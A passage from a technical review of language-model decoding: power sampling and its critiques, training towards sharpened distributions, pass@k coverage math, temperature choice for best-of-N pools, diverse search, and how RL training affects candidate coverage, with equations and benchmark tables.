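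Over hundreds of tokens, a few responses come to hold nearly all the weight, so the sampler checks the weights every 64 tokens. If they are too uneven, it copies the heavily weighted responses, drops the others and resets the weights. At the end, it returns one response, drawn in proportion to the final weights. Azizi and colleagues report 71.5% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B. Their sampler took 1.6 times as long as ordinary decoding, while Metropolis-Hastings took 28 times as long. The sampler still computes 64 responses, but a graphics processor can handle them together.

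### A search for probable text

All three samplers are exact if they run for long enough, but Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that none comes close with a realistic amount of compute. All three have trouble because the differences in log probability between responses are so large. Two versions of a long passage can easily differ by tens of nats, and a difference of 10 nats means that one is about 22,000 times as probable as the other. At such ratios, almost any exponent above 1 leads to the same decision.

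Talwar and colleagues find that the Metropolis-Hastings sampler increasingly accepts a revision only if it is more probable than the old text, and then gets stuck. In the rollout method, the most probable rollout dominates the average. In sequential Monte Carlo, the weight concentrates on a few responses between checks. In a run with 64 responses, the effective number of responses, which discounts those with negligible weight, fell to about 8 within 64 tokens. By the end, the responses had only six distinct beginnings. On one MATH500 question, the outputs had nearly the same log probability whether α was 1.5, 2 or 4, although the power distribution should shift towards more probable text as α rises.

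These diagnostics come from very few questions, but the reasoning behind them is general, and Azizi and colleagues derive the same spreading of the weights. The evidence on α from the other samplers is mixed. Karan and Du found that accuracy hardly changed for exponents above 2, as one would expect from a sampler that ignores α, but Ji and colleagues found that 4 or 5 worked better than 8.

If the samplers are only searching for probable text, a cruder search should work as well. Talwar and colleagues tested this by generating 16 responses at a temperature of 0.25. Every 64 tokens, they kept the four most probable responses and copied them to get back to 16. This resembles beam search with steps of 64 tokens. They also tried best-of-N, choosing the finished response with the highest average log probability per token under the model itself. "Direct training" in the table is their attempt to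 train a model to produce the power distribution.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 1 | 39.0 | 28.6 | 73.1 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 29.1 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1 | 31.4 | 75.4 | 35.1 | 41.7 | 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 31.9 | 76.9 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 28.0 |
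| Best-of-N by own probability | 67.2 | 32.2 | 77.0 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.7 |
| Periodic selection | 70.0 | 29.7 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 45.6 | 26.5 |
| Direct training | collapsed | collapsed | 78.4 | 41.0 | 43.6 | 29.2 |

On MATH500, periodic selection scores within a point of Power-SMC for all three models, so the precise weights seem to matter little there. On GPQA, periodic selection does worse than low temperature, but Power-SMC has no clear advantage over low temperature either.

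Choosing only among finished responses recovers less. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, it gains 4.1 points over low temperature, compared with 7.5 for Power-SMC. Other papers found a similar gap for the same model. Azizi and colleagues got 67.0% from the most probable of 64 responses, and Ji and colleagues got 65.0% from the most probable of 32. Zhou and colleagues' improved Metropolis-Hastings sampler scored higher than low-temperature best-of-N in five of six comparisons when both used the same number of tokens. A likely reason is that selection during generation moves the remaining computation to promising beginnings, whereas best-of-N completes every response.

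Best-of-N also depends on how it measures probability. When Talwar and colleagues ranked responses by total log probability, Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.6% on MATH500, slightly below a single low-temperature sample. Total probability, which the power distribution also uses, favours short responses.

### Training towards the power distribution

A sampler that never reaches its target can't show whether the target is worth reaching. Talwar and colleagues therefore trained models to produce the power distribution in ordinary generation. Their method adjusts a trained copy, with distribution $\pi_\theta$, to minimise

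$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \alpha \log p(y \mid x)\right] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\alpha) - \log Z$$

Z doesn't depend on the training, so reducing the left side reduces the KL term and brings the copy closer to the power distribution. The copy always samples at temperature 1/α, so it only has to learn the missing factor. Training raised α in stages from 1.5 to 4.

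Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then scored 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, higher than with any other method they tried. (According to the paper's text, best-of-N did better on GPQA, but its score in the table is 36.5%.) The lead on GPQA is about nine questions out of 198. For Phi-3.5-mini, direct training scored lower than Power-SMC on MATH500 and about the same as low temperature on GPQA.

The base model Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short outputs. The earlier translation example shows why this can happen. The empty response was about 27 times as probable as one good 20-token translation, so 28 equally probable translations would together outweigh it. At α = 4 the ratio becomes 27⁴, and outweighing the empty response would take more than 500,000 such translations. Raising α therefore brings back the bad modes that exact search found. Talwar and colleagues suggest that instruction training protects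 a model by giving it a strong prior over response length.

The samplers avoid this collapse, apparently because they don't converge. Karan and Du's sampler produced responses on MATH500 that averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary samples. However, the training could be partly responsible for the collapse. Minimising this form of KL can leave a model covering only part of the target, and because Z is unknown, the loss doesn't show how far the model still is from the target.

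Another October 2026 paper, *Sharpen Without Search* by Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, had much more success with training. The method starts with two copies of a model and trains one of them. The trained copy writes 16 responses to each question, and the frozen copy's probabilities determine how much each response counts in training. The method also discards some partial responses and copies others, as in Power-SMC. It doesn't use known correct answers.

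At a temperature of 0.25, this training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 70.1% to 78.5%. Two further runs reached 79.5% and 81.3%. In a separate test, the trained model scored 78.4% with one response, close to the original model's 79.2% with a 16-response sampler. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only about 3 points. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues caution that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves under many kinds of training, even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so gains on other models are better evidence.

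Two departures from the power distribution help to explain why base models did not collapse in these experiments. The method adjusts the weights of finished responses so that stopping early gives them no advantage, and the trained models stayed well short of the target. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model's next-token probabilities before and after training, and estimated that it had learned an exponent between 1.19 and 2.02, although the target was 4. This estimate can't distinguish sharpening whole responses from lowering the temperature, but a separate estimate for Qwen2.5-Math-7B also found that training fell short, removing only about a fifth of the divergence from the power distribution.

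The two papers reach different conclusions about how much a model can gain from this kind of training, but their results are compatible, because moving partway towards the power distribution can help considerably even if getting very close to it can be harmful.

### When more sharpening helps

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, also from October, give an exact condition for a single question. Let P(α) be the probability that a response from the power distribution is correct. Then

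$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(\alpha)\,(1 - P(\alpha))\,\delta(\alpha)$$

where δ is the average log probability of correct responses minus that of incorrect ones, with both averages taken under the current power distribution. More sharpening helps if δ is positive and does harm if it is negative. If "Yes always" is the only correct response in the example, δ is 0.28 at α = 1, and the formula gives a slope of 0.068. If "no" is correct, the slope is −0.068.

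The sign of δ can change as α increases. As α goes to infinity, δ approaches the gap between the most probable correct response and the most probable incorrect one. If correct responses are more probable on average but the most probable response is empty, sharpening improves the output at first but eventually makes it almost always empty.

This condition links the benefits of sharpening to Zenn and Geiping's finding that, among responses to the same question, probability and correctness were positively correlated on average only on MATH500. Power sampling has also shown its most consistent gains on MATH500. It might help much less on tasks where probability predicts correctness poorly.

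The best exponent varies between questions because δ does. Xiao and colleagues tried five exponents on 20 MATH500 questions. The best exponent for one question was 16, while another question was always answered correctly at α = 2. Compared with using the best exponent for each question, a fixed α of 2 scored 13 percentage points lower on average, and a fixed α of 4 scored 17 points lower. These gaps are probably overestimates, because the highest of five noisy scores is likely to be high partly by chance. The experiment also used the Metropolis-Hastings sampler, whose output may not change with α as the power distribution does.

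The correct responses are unknown at test time, so Xiao and colleagues' method adjusts α using agreement between sampled answers as a substitute for correctness. They report consistent improvements over a fixed exponent. Like majority voting, however, the method can fail when the most common answer is wrong, because agreement can then push α in the wrong direction.

### Drawing several sharpened responses

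Talwar and colleagues found that concentrating probability on likely responses can make repeated samples more or less useful, depending on the strength of the sharpening. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500, direct training at α = 1.5 raised pass@k above that of the original model when k was large, while stronger sharpening lowered it. They conclude that mild sharpening brings out correct reasoning that the model seldom samples.

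One model on one benchmark is weak evidence for that conclusion. The trained model also sampled at a temperature of 1/1.5 (about 0.67), so the lower temperature may explain some of the improvement. The distillation results fit the same pattern, though. At temperature 1, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues' training raised the share of MATH500 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in four attempts from 82.0 to 88.5%. At temperature 0.25, it raised the share only from 85.0 to 86.0%.

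How well the samplers do over repeated attempts depends on what counts as an attempt. Azizi and colleagues ran Power-SMC separately for each attempt and solved about 98% of MATH500 problems within 16 attempts with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO levelled off near 90%, in line with other evidence that reinforcement learning reduces diversity. Talwar and colleagues counted the parallel responses within one Power-SMC run as attempts, and pass@k was poor. Most of those responses share one of a few beginnings, so 64 of them give a reward model far fewer than 64 distinct alternatives to choose from. Separate runs provide more variety, but each needs its own set of parallel responses.

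## How the decoding strategy sets the candidate pool

The candidate pool is the set of responses that a reward model scores for one prompt, and its coverage is the probability that at least one of them is good. The probability that best-of-N returns a good response can't exceed the coverage, however accurate the reward model is.

### Coverage from independent samples

Let p be the probability that one sample is good. One sample is then bad with probability 1 − p, and N independent samples are all bad with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case the pool contains a good response, so

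$$\text{coverage} = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

The decoding rule affects coverage by changing p. The table gives the coverage of four samples in the three-response example, depending on which response is the only good one.

| Rule | Only "Yes always" is good | Only "No sorry" is good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 1 | 0.870 | 0.716 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.770 | 0.728 |
| Power, α = 2 | 0.920 | 0.617 |
| Top-p, p = 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

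The power distribution has the highest coverage when the good response is the most probable one, but it has lower coverage than sampling at either temperature when the good response is the least probable. Top-p at 0.5 produces only "No never", so its coverage of the other two responses is zero for any number of samples.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls the formula an upper bound because real coverage falls below it whenever samples are correlated. This holds when samples tend to resemble one another, as in a Power-SMC run. If all four are identical copies of one sample, for example, coverage of "Yes always" is 0.4. But coverage can exceed the formula's value if the procedure makes repeated samples less likely than independent sampling would.

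Even independent samples repeat themselves. The expected number of distinct responses among N samples is the sum, over all responses, of the probability that each appears at least once:

$$\sum_y \left[1 - (1 - p(y \mid x))^N\right]$$

Four unmodified samples from the example contain on average 2.4 distinct responses but only 1.8 distinct answers, because "No never" and "No sorry" both mean no. When we use a reward model to pick a correct answer, a second wording of the same wrong answer doesn't help.

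### Estimating coverage on a benchmark

Researchers usually report average coverage over a set of problems as pass@k. They draw n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, use the standard estimator for one problem:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

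The fraction is the share of k-sample subsets that contain no correct sample. Each subset is a set of k independent samples, so averaging over the subsets gives an unbiased estimate. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 subsets, and 56 contain no correct sample. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.778. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the coverage formula would give 0.672. Estimates made this way are too low on average, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p.

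The pass@k estimator is undefined when k exceeds n, the number of samples per problem, so claims about larger pools have to extrapolate. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that even an unlimited number of benchmark problems would not remove the need to extrapolate. The results determine only the first n moments of the distribution of success rates p (the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ). For example, 50% accuracy with one sample per problem is consistent with a pass@10 of 0.999 if every problem has a success rate of 0.5, but also with a pass@10 of 0.5 if the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest.

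### Why average accuracy does not predict coverage

Two prompts with success rates of 0.5 and 0.01 have an average accuracy of 0.255. With 100 samples each, their coverages are about 1 and 0.634, or 0.817 on average. If both prompts had a success rate of 0.255, the average accuracy would be the same, but both coverages would be practically 1. Coverage at large N depends mostly on how many prompts have a success rate close to zero, and these prompts contribute very little to average accuracy.

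The same fact determines the shape of the curve as k grows. If the density of success rates near zero is approximately $C p^{\,b-1}$, then for large k

$$1 - \text{pass@}k \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) both derive this power law. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, then b = 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1). Halving it takes about twice as many samples each time. With b = 0.5, each halving takes four times as many. For a single prompt with p = 0.5, by contrast, every additional sample halves the chance of failure.

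*Don't Let Gains FADE* also covers benchmarks where very few problems have a success rate close to zero. On these benchmarks, the unsolved share falls faster than any power of k. Problems with a success rate of exactly zero put a ceiling on coverage. *When More Sampling Hurts* treats this ceiling as a limit of the model, which no amount of sampling can remove. But a truncation rule can also create a ceiling by removing every correct response to a problem.

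### Sampling thousands of times

In 2024, Brown and colleagues studied large-scale repeated sampling in *Large Language Monkeys*. According to *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, they fitted their coverage curves with exponentiated power laws, in which the logarithm of coverage approaches zero as a power of the number of samples.

Wu and colleagues looked for the point where such a curve stops rising. They drew 13,312 samples per problem from Qwen3-4B at a temperature of 0.7, on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Coverage rose up to 1,024 samples. Beyond that, the model produced correct final answers to some further problems, but GPT-5 checked the reasoning and found none of these solutions valid. Wu and colleagues conclude that the curve plateaus and that some problems remain unsolved no matter how many samples one draws.

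Lucky guesses are a concern at this scale. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time, and almost certainly within 13,312. The conclusion that more sampling can never help is less secure, because a problem the model validly solves once in 100,000 samples on average would have an 88% chance of remaining unsolved after 13,312. The long run also covered only one model, one temperature and 30 problems.

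### How many samples best-of-N needs

Chen, Huang and others relate the number of samples to a property of the model. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, compare the model's distribution p with a target distribution $\pi_T$ that produces good responses to the task. They define the coverage profile as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_M(\pi_T \,\|\, p) = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi_T}\left[\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} \ge M\right]$$

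This is the probability that a response drawn from the target is at least M times less probable under the model. Despite the name, a smaller value is better. Suppose the target always gives the same correct answer, and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.012, as Gemma did with "Volvo". The answer is then about 83 times less probable under the model, so it counts as missed for M = 50 but not for M = 100.

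Best-of-N succeeds if the profile is small and N is somewhat larger than M. For any ε above zero, if $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ is at most one half and

$$N \ge 2M \ln(1/\varepsilon)$$

then the average reward of best-of-N falls short of the target's by at most $\mathrm{Cov}_M + \varepsilon$. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, 922 samples are enough. The case of a single good answer shows where the logarithm comes from. If the model gives that answer a probability of at least 1/M, then N samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − 1/M)^N, which is below $e^{-N/M}$. Setting this equal to ε gives N = M ln(1/ε), and the general result needs an additional factor of 2.

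A small coverage profile is also necessary for best-of-N to do nearly as well as the target on every task. For any model, target and N of at least 2, there is a task on which the expected reward of best-of-N is below the target's by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. The task gives a reward of 1 only to responses that are at least 2N times less probable under the model than under the target. If the target produces such responses with probability s, the model produces them with probability at most s/(2N). The chance that N samples include one is therefore at most N × s/(2N), or s/2, while the target's expected reward is s.

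The lower bound applies to that constructed task, not to every task. In a real task, other responses that the model often generates might also be acceptable. Both results also assume that the reward model gives the true reward. The target distribution is unknown for most tasks, so the coverage profile is more useful for explaining why best-of-N works than for choosing N.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the coverage profile predicts pass@N better than the usual training loss, which measures the average log probability the model gives to the training text. They trained small models to find paths through graphs. Each graph had four valid paths, and the training data used one of them. A parity rule selected the path in 90% of graphs, and the opposite rule selected it in the other 10%. The models could not learn to tell the two groups apart. As training went on, the fit to the data kept improving,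 but the coverage profile was best partway through and then got worse. For large N, the profile predicted pass@N better than the loss did.

A simplified version with two candidate paths shows how this can happen. A model that gives each path a probability of 0.5 is right on half of single samples, and ten samples include the right path 99.9% of the time. A model that matches the 90–10 split has a lower loss and is right on 82% of single samples, but ten samples include the right path only 96.5% of the time, because the model rarely writes the path that the smaller group of graphs requires.

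### The best temperature for a given pool size

*CarBoN* (2025) finds that the best temperature rises with N, and gives the reason that there is no point in drawing 100 nearly identical responses. For a single prompt, this reason doesn't hold if the samples are independent and the user can recognise any correct answer. Coverage then always rises with p, so the temperature that gives the highest p is best for every N, even if that temperature is low and the responses are nearly identical.

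Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, shows that the best temperature for a benchmark can still change with k, because different prompts respond differently to temperature. Averaged over prompts, the effect of a small change in temperature is

$$\frac{d}{dT}\,\text{pass@}k = k\;\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^{k-1}\,\frac{dp}{dT}\right]$$

At k = 1, every prompt has the same weight. At k = 100, the weight is about 37 for a prompt with p = 0.01 and practically zero for one with p = 0.5. So if a higher temperature helps hard prompts and hurts easy ones, the best temperature rises with k.

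Jeong works out two examples with a temperature T between 0 and 1. In the first, half of the prompts have a success rate of 0.60 − 0.30T and half have 0.25 + 0.15T. In the second, a fifth of the prompts have a success rate of 0.7 − 0.6T and the rest have 0.2 + 0.6T.

| Best temperature at k = | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | very large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First example | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
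| Second example | 1 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

In both examples, the best temperature moves towards the point where the two groups have equal success rates, because the less successful group determines coverage at large k. In the second example, the best temperature falls because most prompts benefit from a high temperature and the others become the less successful group.

Experiments mostly show that the best temperature rises with N, the number of samples. Jeong reports that the 2021 study of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, found the best temperature to be about 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100 in one model. *CarBoN* found higher optimal temperatures both for larger N and for harder problems. However, in *S* (2025), a study of code generation, moderate temperatures up to 0.7 improved pass@N, but 0.95 brought no further improvement.

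In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) report the most detailed measurements. They tested four models with up to 20 billion parameters on programming, mathematics and questions about what people believe. For each question, they typically drew 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For almost every question, the success rate peaked at a single temperature and fell on both sides of it, or fell steadily from T = 0 if greedy decoding already gave the right answer.

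They define the hardness of a question as

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln(1-p)}$$

with p measured at the question's best temperature. This is the number of samples that gives a coverage of 1 − 1/e, or 63%. A question with p = 0.01 has a hardness of about 99.5. An additional sample raises coverage most when H equals the number of samples already drawn. Much easier questions are already solved, and much harder ones will probably stay unsolved anyway. The gain stays above 37% of its maximum over roughly a twentyfold range of hardness. For a pool of 100, that range corresponds to success rates between about 0.2% and 3%.

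A user should therefore choose the temperature by measuring pass@N at the N they intend to use, rather than by comparing average accuracy. The test set doesn't need to closely match the difficulty of future questions. When Orly and colleagues randomly changed the weights given to easier and harder questions in choosing the temperature, coverage usually fell by less than 10%, even after large changes.

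### Mixing temperatures

If the best temperature differs between questions, a pool could include samples from several temperatures. Wu and colleagues drew 1,024 samples at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2 and added one greedy response. Across four Qwen3 models and five benchmarks, coverage averaged 7.3 percentage points higher than with 1,024 samples at a temperature of 0.6, but the mixed pools were about 12 times as large.

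The long run at a single temperature is a fairer comparison. Mixing temperatures raised Qwen3-4B's coverage on AIME 2025 by 6.7 points (two problems out of 30) over 13,312 samples at 0.7, compared with 13.3 points over the smaller pool at 0.6. Some of the other gains may come from guessing. The largest, from 37 to 55% for Qwen3-1.7B, was on Hi-ToM, a multiple-choice test of reasoning about beliefs, where a pool that contains every option is certain to include the right one. GPT-5 checked the reasoning behind the answers only for AIME.

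Wu and colleagues also argue that some hard problems can be solved only at particular temperatures. In their case study, Qwen3-4B had to count the zeros of sin(7π sin(5x)) between 0 and 2π. It succeeded in 2 of 1,024 samples at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9. That difference could easily be due to chance. If the success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, 1,024 samples would contain no success about 13% of the time.

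Orly and colleagues looked for the best possible mixture. If $p_{ij}$ is the success rate on question i at temperature j, and $K_j$ is the number of samples at that temperature, the average probability of failure over n questions is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \prod_j (1-p_{ij})^{K_j}$$

This function is convex if the $K_j$ can be fractions, so software can find the minimum efficiently and then round the $K_j$ to whole numbers. The best mixture did about 10% better than any one fixed temperature for at least some pool sizes. Choosing the single temperature separately for each pool size removed most of that advantage. An even mixture did somewhat worse than a well-chosen single temperature.

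The gain from mixing temperatures is small because it leaves fewer samples for each one. Suppose two questions each have a success rate of 0.02 at their own best temperature and practically zero at the other's. A pool of 100 samples, split equally between the two temperatures, covers each question with probability 1 − 0.98^50, or 0.64. If the whole pool instead uses one temperature in between, the probability is 0.78 if both questions have a success rate of 0.015 there, but 0.39 if the rate is 0.005. Mixing gives better coverage roughly when the success rate at the shared temperature is less than half the rate at each question's best temperature. Orly and colleagues found that questions of similar hardness usually share temperatures that keep at least half of the best success rate, although this overlap shrinks slowly as questions get harder.

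On this evidence, tuning a single temperature to the pool size is better than mixing temperatures evenly. An even mixture is reasonable when tuning isn't possible, because part of the pool will always be sampled near a suitable temperature.

### Searches that avoid duplicates

Other methods ensure that the members of a pool differ. In sampling without replacement, the software removes each response from the distribution after drawing it, by recording the probability used up along each path. After it draws "No never", which has probability 0.33, a probability of 0.27 remains for responses that start with "No" and 0.40 for those that start with "Yes". The next response therefore starts with "Yes" with probability 0.40/0.67, or about 0.60, instead of 0.40.

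Beam search also returns distinct responses if the software keeps the whole beam and not just the most probable response, but these responses often share a long beginning. Diverse beam search counteracts this by dividing the beam into groups and lowering a token's score if an earlier group chose it at the same step. With two groups of one response each, the first group produces "No never", and the second starts with "Yes" instead if the penalty exceeds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. A simpler method, branching on the first token, starts one response from each of the most probable first tokens and continues each by greedy decoding.

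The table compares these methods for a pool of only two responses in the example.

| Method | Coverage of "Yes always" | Coverage of "No sorry" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two independent samples | 0.640 | 0.467 |
| Without replacement | 0.745 | 0.583 |
| Beam search, width 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Diverse beam search, penalty 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Branching on the first token | 1 | 0 |

Sampling without replacement improves coverage of both responses. The other three methods are deterministic, and here they all return "No never" and "Yes always" every time. Running them again would not add "No sorry", but drawing more independent samples eventually would.

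Removing exact duplicates is most useful when answers are short. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 on the Volvo B58 question, so about three-quarters of an ordinary pool would be copies of it. Once the software has drawn and removed "BMW", the probability of drawing "Volvo" next rises from 0.012 to 0.050. Long responses rarely repeat word for word. In Eikema and Aziz's Sinhala-English test, all 1,000 samples were different for most inputs, so sampling without replacement would have changed almost nothing. Avoiding repeated answers in long responses requires comparing their meanings.

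Experiments by Sok and colleagues showed that varying the start of a response can produce many answers that greedy decoding misses, but that the model's own confidence is a poor way to choose among the candidates.

### Asking for many answers at once

A user can also ask the model to list different answers in one response. Each answer then depends on those before it, so the model can avoid repeating them. The coverage formula for independent samples doesn't apply, because the whole list is a single sample from the distribution for a different prompt.

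In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used such prompts with 18 open models on questions that have many valid answers, such as requests for a joke. Asking for all the answers at once produced a more diverse set than asking for one or two at a time. Their measure, diversity coverage, groups answers with the same meaning, adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers, and divides the total by the highest score that a set of the same size could reach. For open-ended questions, a classifier determines whether two answers are equivalent, and a reward model scores their quality.

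Lists still contain many duplicates. On NB-WildChat, a set of 1,000 questions from real conversations, 50 answers from a randomly chosen model included only 27.8 distinct ones on average. The model with the best overall score produced 42.6. These counts are approximate, since the classifier used to identify duplicates agreed with human judgements on only 79% of pairs in its test set.

### Varying the plan before solving

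When each answer needs long reasoning, listing complete answers is impractical, but the model can list possible approaches and then work out each one separately. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) compare two versions of this idea in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*. In Verbalized Sampling, the model lists several approaches and estimates a probability for each. In GROOT, the model writes a tree of the main decisions in a problem, such as which algorithm and which data structure to use, and then gives several paths from the root to a leaf. Any two paths must differ in at least one decision. In both versions, each approach then goes into a separate prompt with the original problem, and the model writes a full response.

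Gurung and colleagues developed these methods to collect training data, but they also measured the pools. In one task, Qwen3-4B planned the next passage of a story, about 200 words long. They scored each plan by how much it reduced perplexity on the author's actual passage. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. The table gives the share of 6,295 passages for which at least one of 16 plans reduced perplexity by 5% or more.

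| Sampling method | Standard temperature | Temperature 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent samples | 30.5% | 84.6% |
| GROOT | 44.1% | 85.2% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 45.0% | 84.4% |

Listing approaches first raises coverage by about half at the standard temperature. Raising the temperature alone increases coverage far more, and at the higher temperature, listing approaches first makes almost no difference. This comparison uses a low threshold, whereas Gurung and colleagues call a plan "high-quality" only if it reduces perplexity by at least 15%, and such plans are very rare.

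Gurung and colleagues also tested competitive programming, using only problems that the model had solved in at most 2 of 64 ordinary attempts. With the same number of samples, both planning methods produced more correct solutions than ordinary sampling. This choice of problems favours the planning methods because it leaves out problems that ordinary sampling solves often, including any on which planning would have done worse. The planning step also requires one additional response per problem, which the researchers do not count in the sampling budget.

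### Pooling several models

A pool can also combine responses from different models, which helps when the models do well on different prompts. Suppose one model has success rates of 0.5 and 0.01 on two prompts, and another has the reverse. Ten samples per prompt from either model give an average coverage of 0.55, but five from each give 0.97. For a single prompt, combining models has no advantage over using whichever model has the higher success rate.

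Liu and colleagues measured how much real models complement each other by comparing answers from the best overall model with answers from the best model for each question, keeping the total at 50 answers. The table gives diversity coverage on 23 simple questions with a fixed list of valid answers, such as naming a country in North America, and on two sets of open-ended questions.

| Source of the 50 answers | Simple questions | NB-Curated | NB-WildChat |
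| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best overall model | 96.9% | 47.0% | 23.8% |
| Two best overall models, 25 each | 97.1% | 45.6% | 25.6% |
| Random model for each question | 92.7% | 37.5% | 18.1% |
| Best model for each question | 97.9% | 59.6% | 33.0% |

Combining the two best models helps little and lowers the score on NB-Curated. Choosing the best model for each question appears to help much more, but doing so requires generating and scoring answers from all 18 models. Picking the highest of 18 noisy scores also exaggerates the gain. Liu and colleagues report that no single model dominates among newer versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini either.

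A classifier called a router removes the need to run every model by predicting from the question which one will give the best set of answers. The most successful version uses each candidate model's hidden state for the question. On NB-WildChat questions not used in training, it reached 26.3%, against 23.8% for the best overall model and 33.0% for choosing the best model for each question. It showed no significant improvement on NB-Curated, whose questions differed from the training data. A version that used a separate text encoder scored 40.7% there, against 38.6% for the model that had done best on the training questions.

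The router's gain on NB-WildChat came from better answers, not more variety. Its pools had fewer distinct answers than those of the best overall model (38.1 against 42.6), but those answers had a higher average quality score (3.5 against 2.9).

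## How training narrows or widens the candidate pool

Routers, planning prompts and mixed temperatures leave models unchanged. Training changes the model's distribution, so it can add good candidates to a pool or remove them. Reasoning models usually go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a program or a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

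### The objective and its solution

Let p be the base model's distribution, π the trained model's, and r(x, y) the reward for response y to prompt x. A common objective is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the base model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

Here β sets the price of moving away from p. The best π is the base distribution with each response's probability reweighted by its reward:

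$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

Substituting this definition into the objective gives β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*). Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π\*.

Suppose "Yes always" is the only correct response in the three-response example and has a reward of 1, the other two have a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. The weight of "Yes always" grows by a factor of e², about 7.39, and after renormalising, its probability rises from 0.40 to 0.83. The probability of "No never" falls to 0.09 and that of "No sorry" to 0.08.

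When every correct response scores 1 and every wrong one scores 0, this solution can't reduce coverage. On every prompt where the success rate is strictly between 0 and 1, it raises that rate and therefore raises coverage for every pool size. It also preserves the relative proportions of the correct responses. Finer-grained scores can do more harm because they change those proportions. With β = 0.02, the solution multiplies the probability of a response that scores 1.0 by a factor 148 times as large as the one for an equally good response that scores 0.9.

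Real training departs from the exact solution. Many recipes drop the penalty, and then a model that always writes the same correct solution scores as well as one that can produce ten. Training also uses few samples per prompt. GRPO typically compares about eight responses to the same prompt. If the success rate is 0.01, all eight are wrong 92% of the time, and GRPO has no correct response to compare with the wrong ones. Meanwhile, updates for other prompts change the same weights and can make the correct solution even rarer.

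### Higher accuracy, lower coverage

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) affects large pools of responses. In RLVR, a program checks the final answer or runs tests on the code. They compared trained models with the models they started from, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Both wrote up to 1,024 responses per problem, using the same prompts and the same decoding rule (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95).

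The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the starting models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In a more controlled run, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and held out another 821.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
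| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
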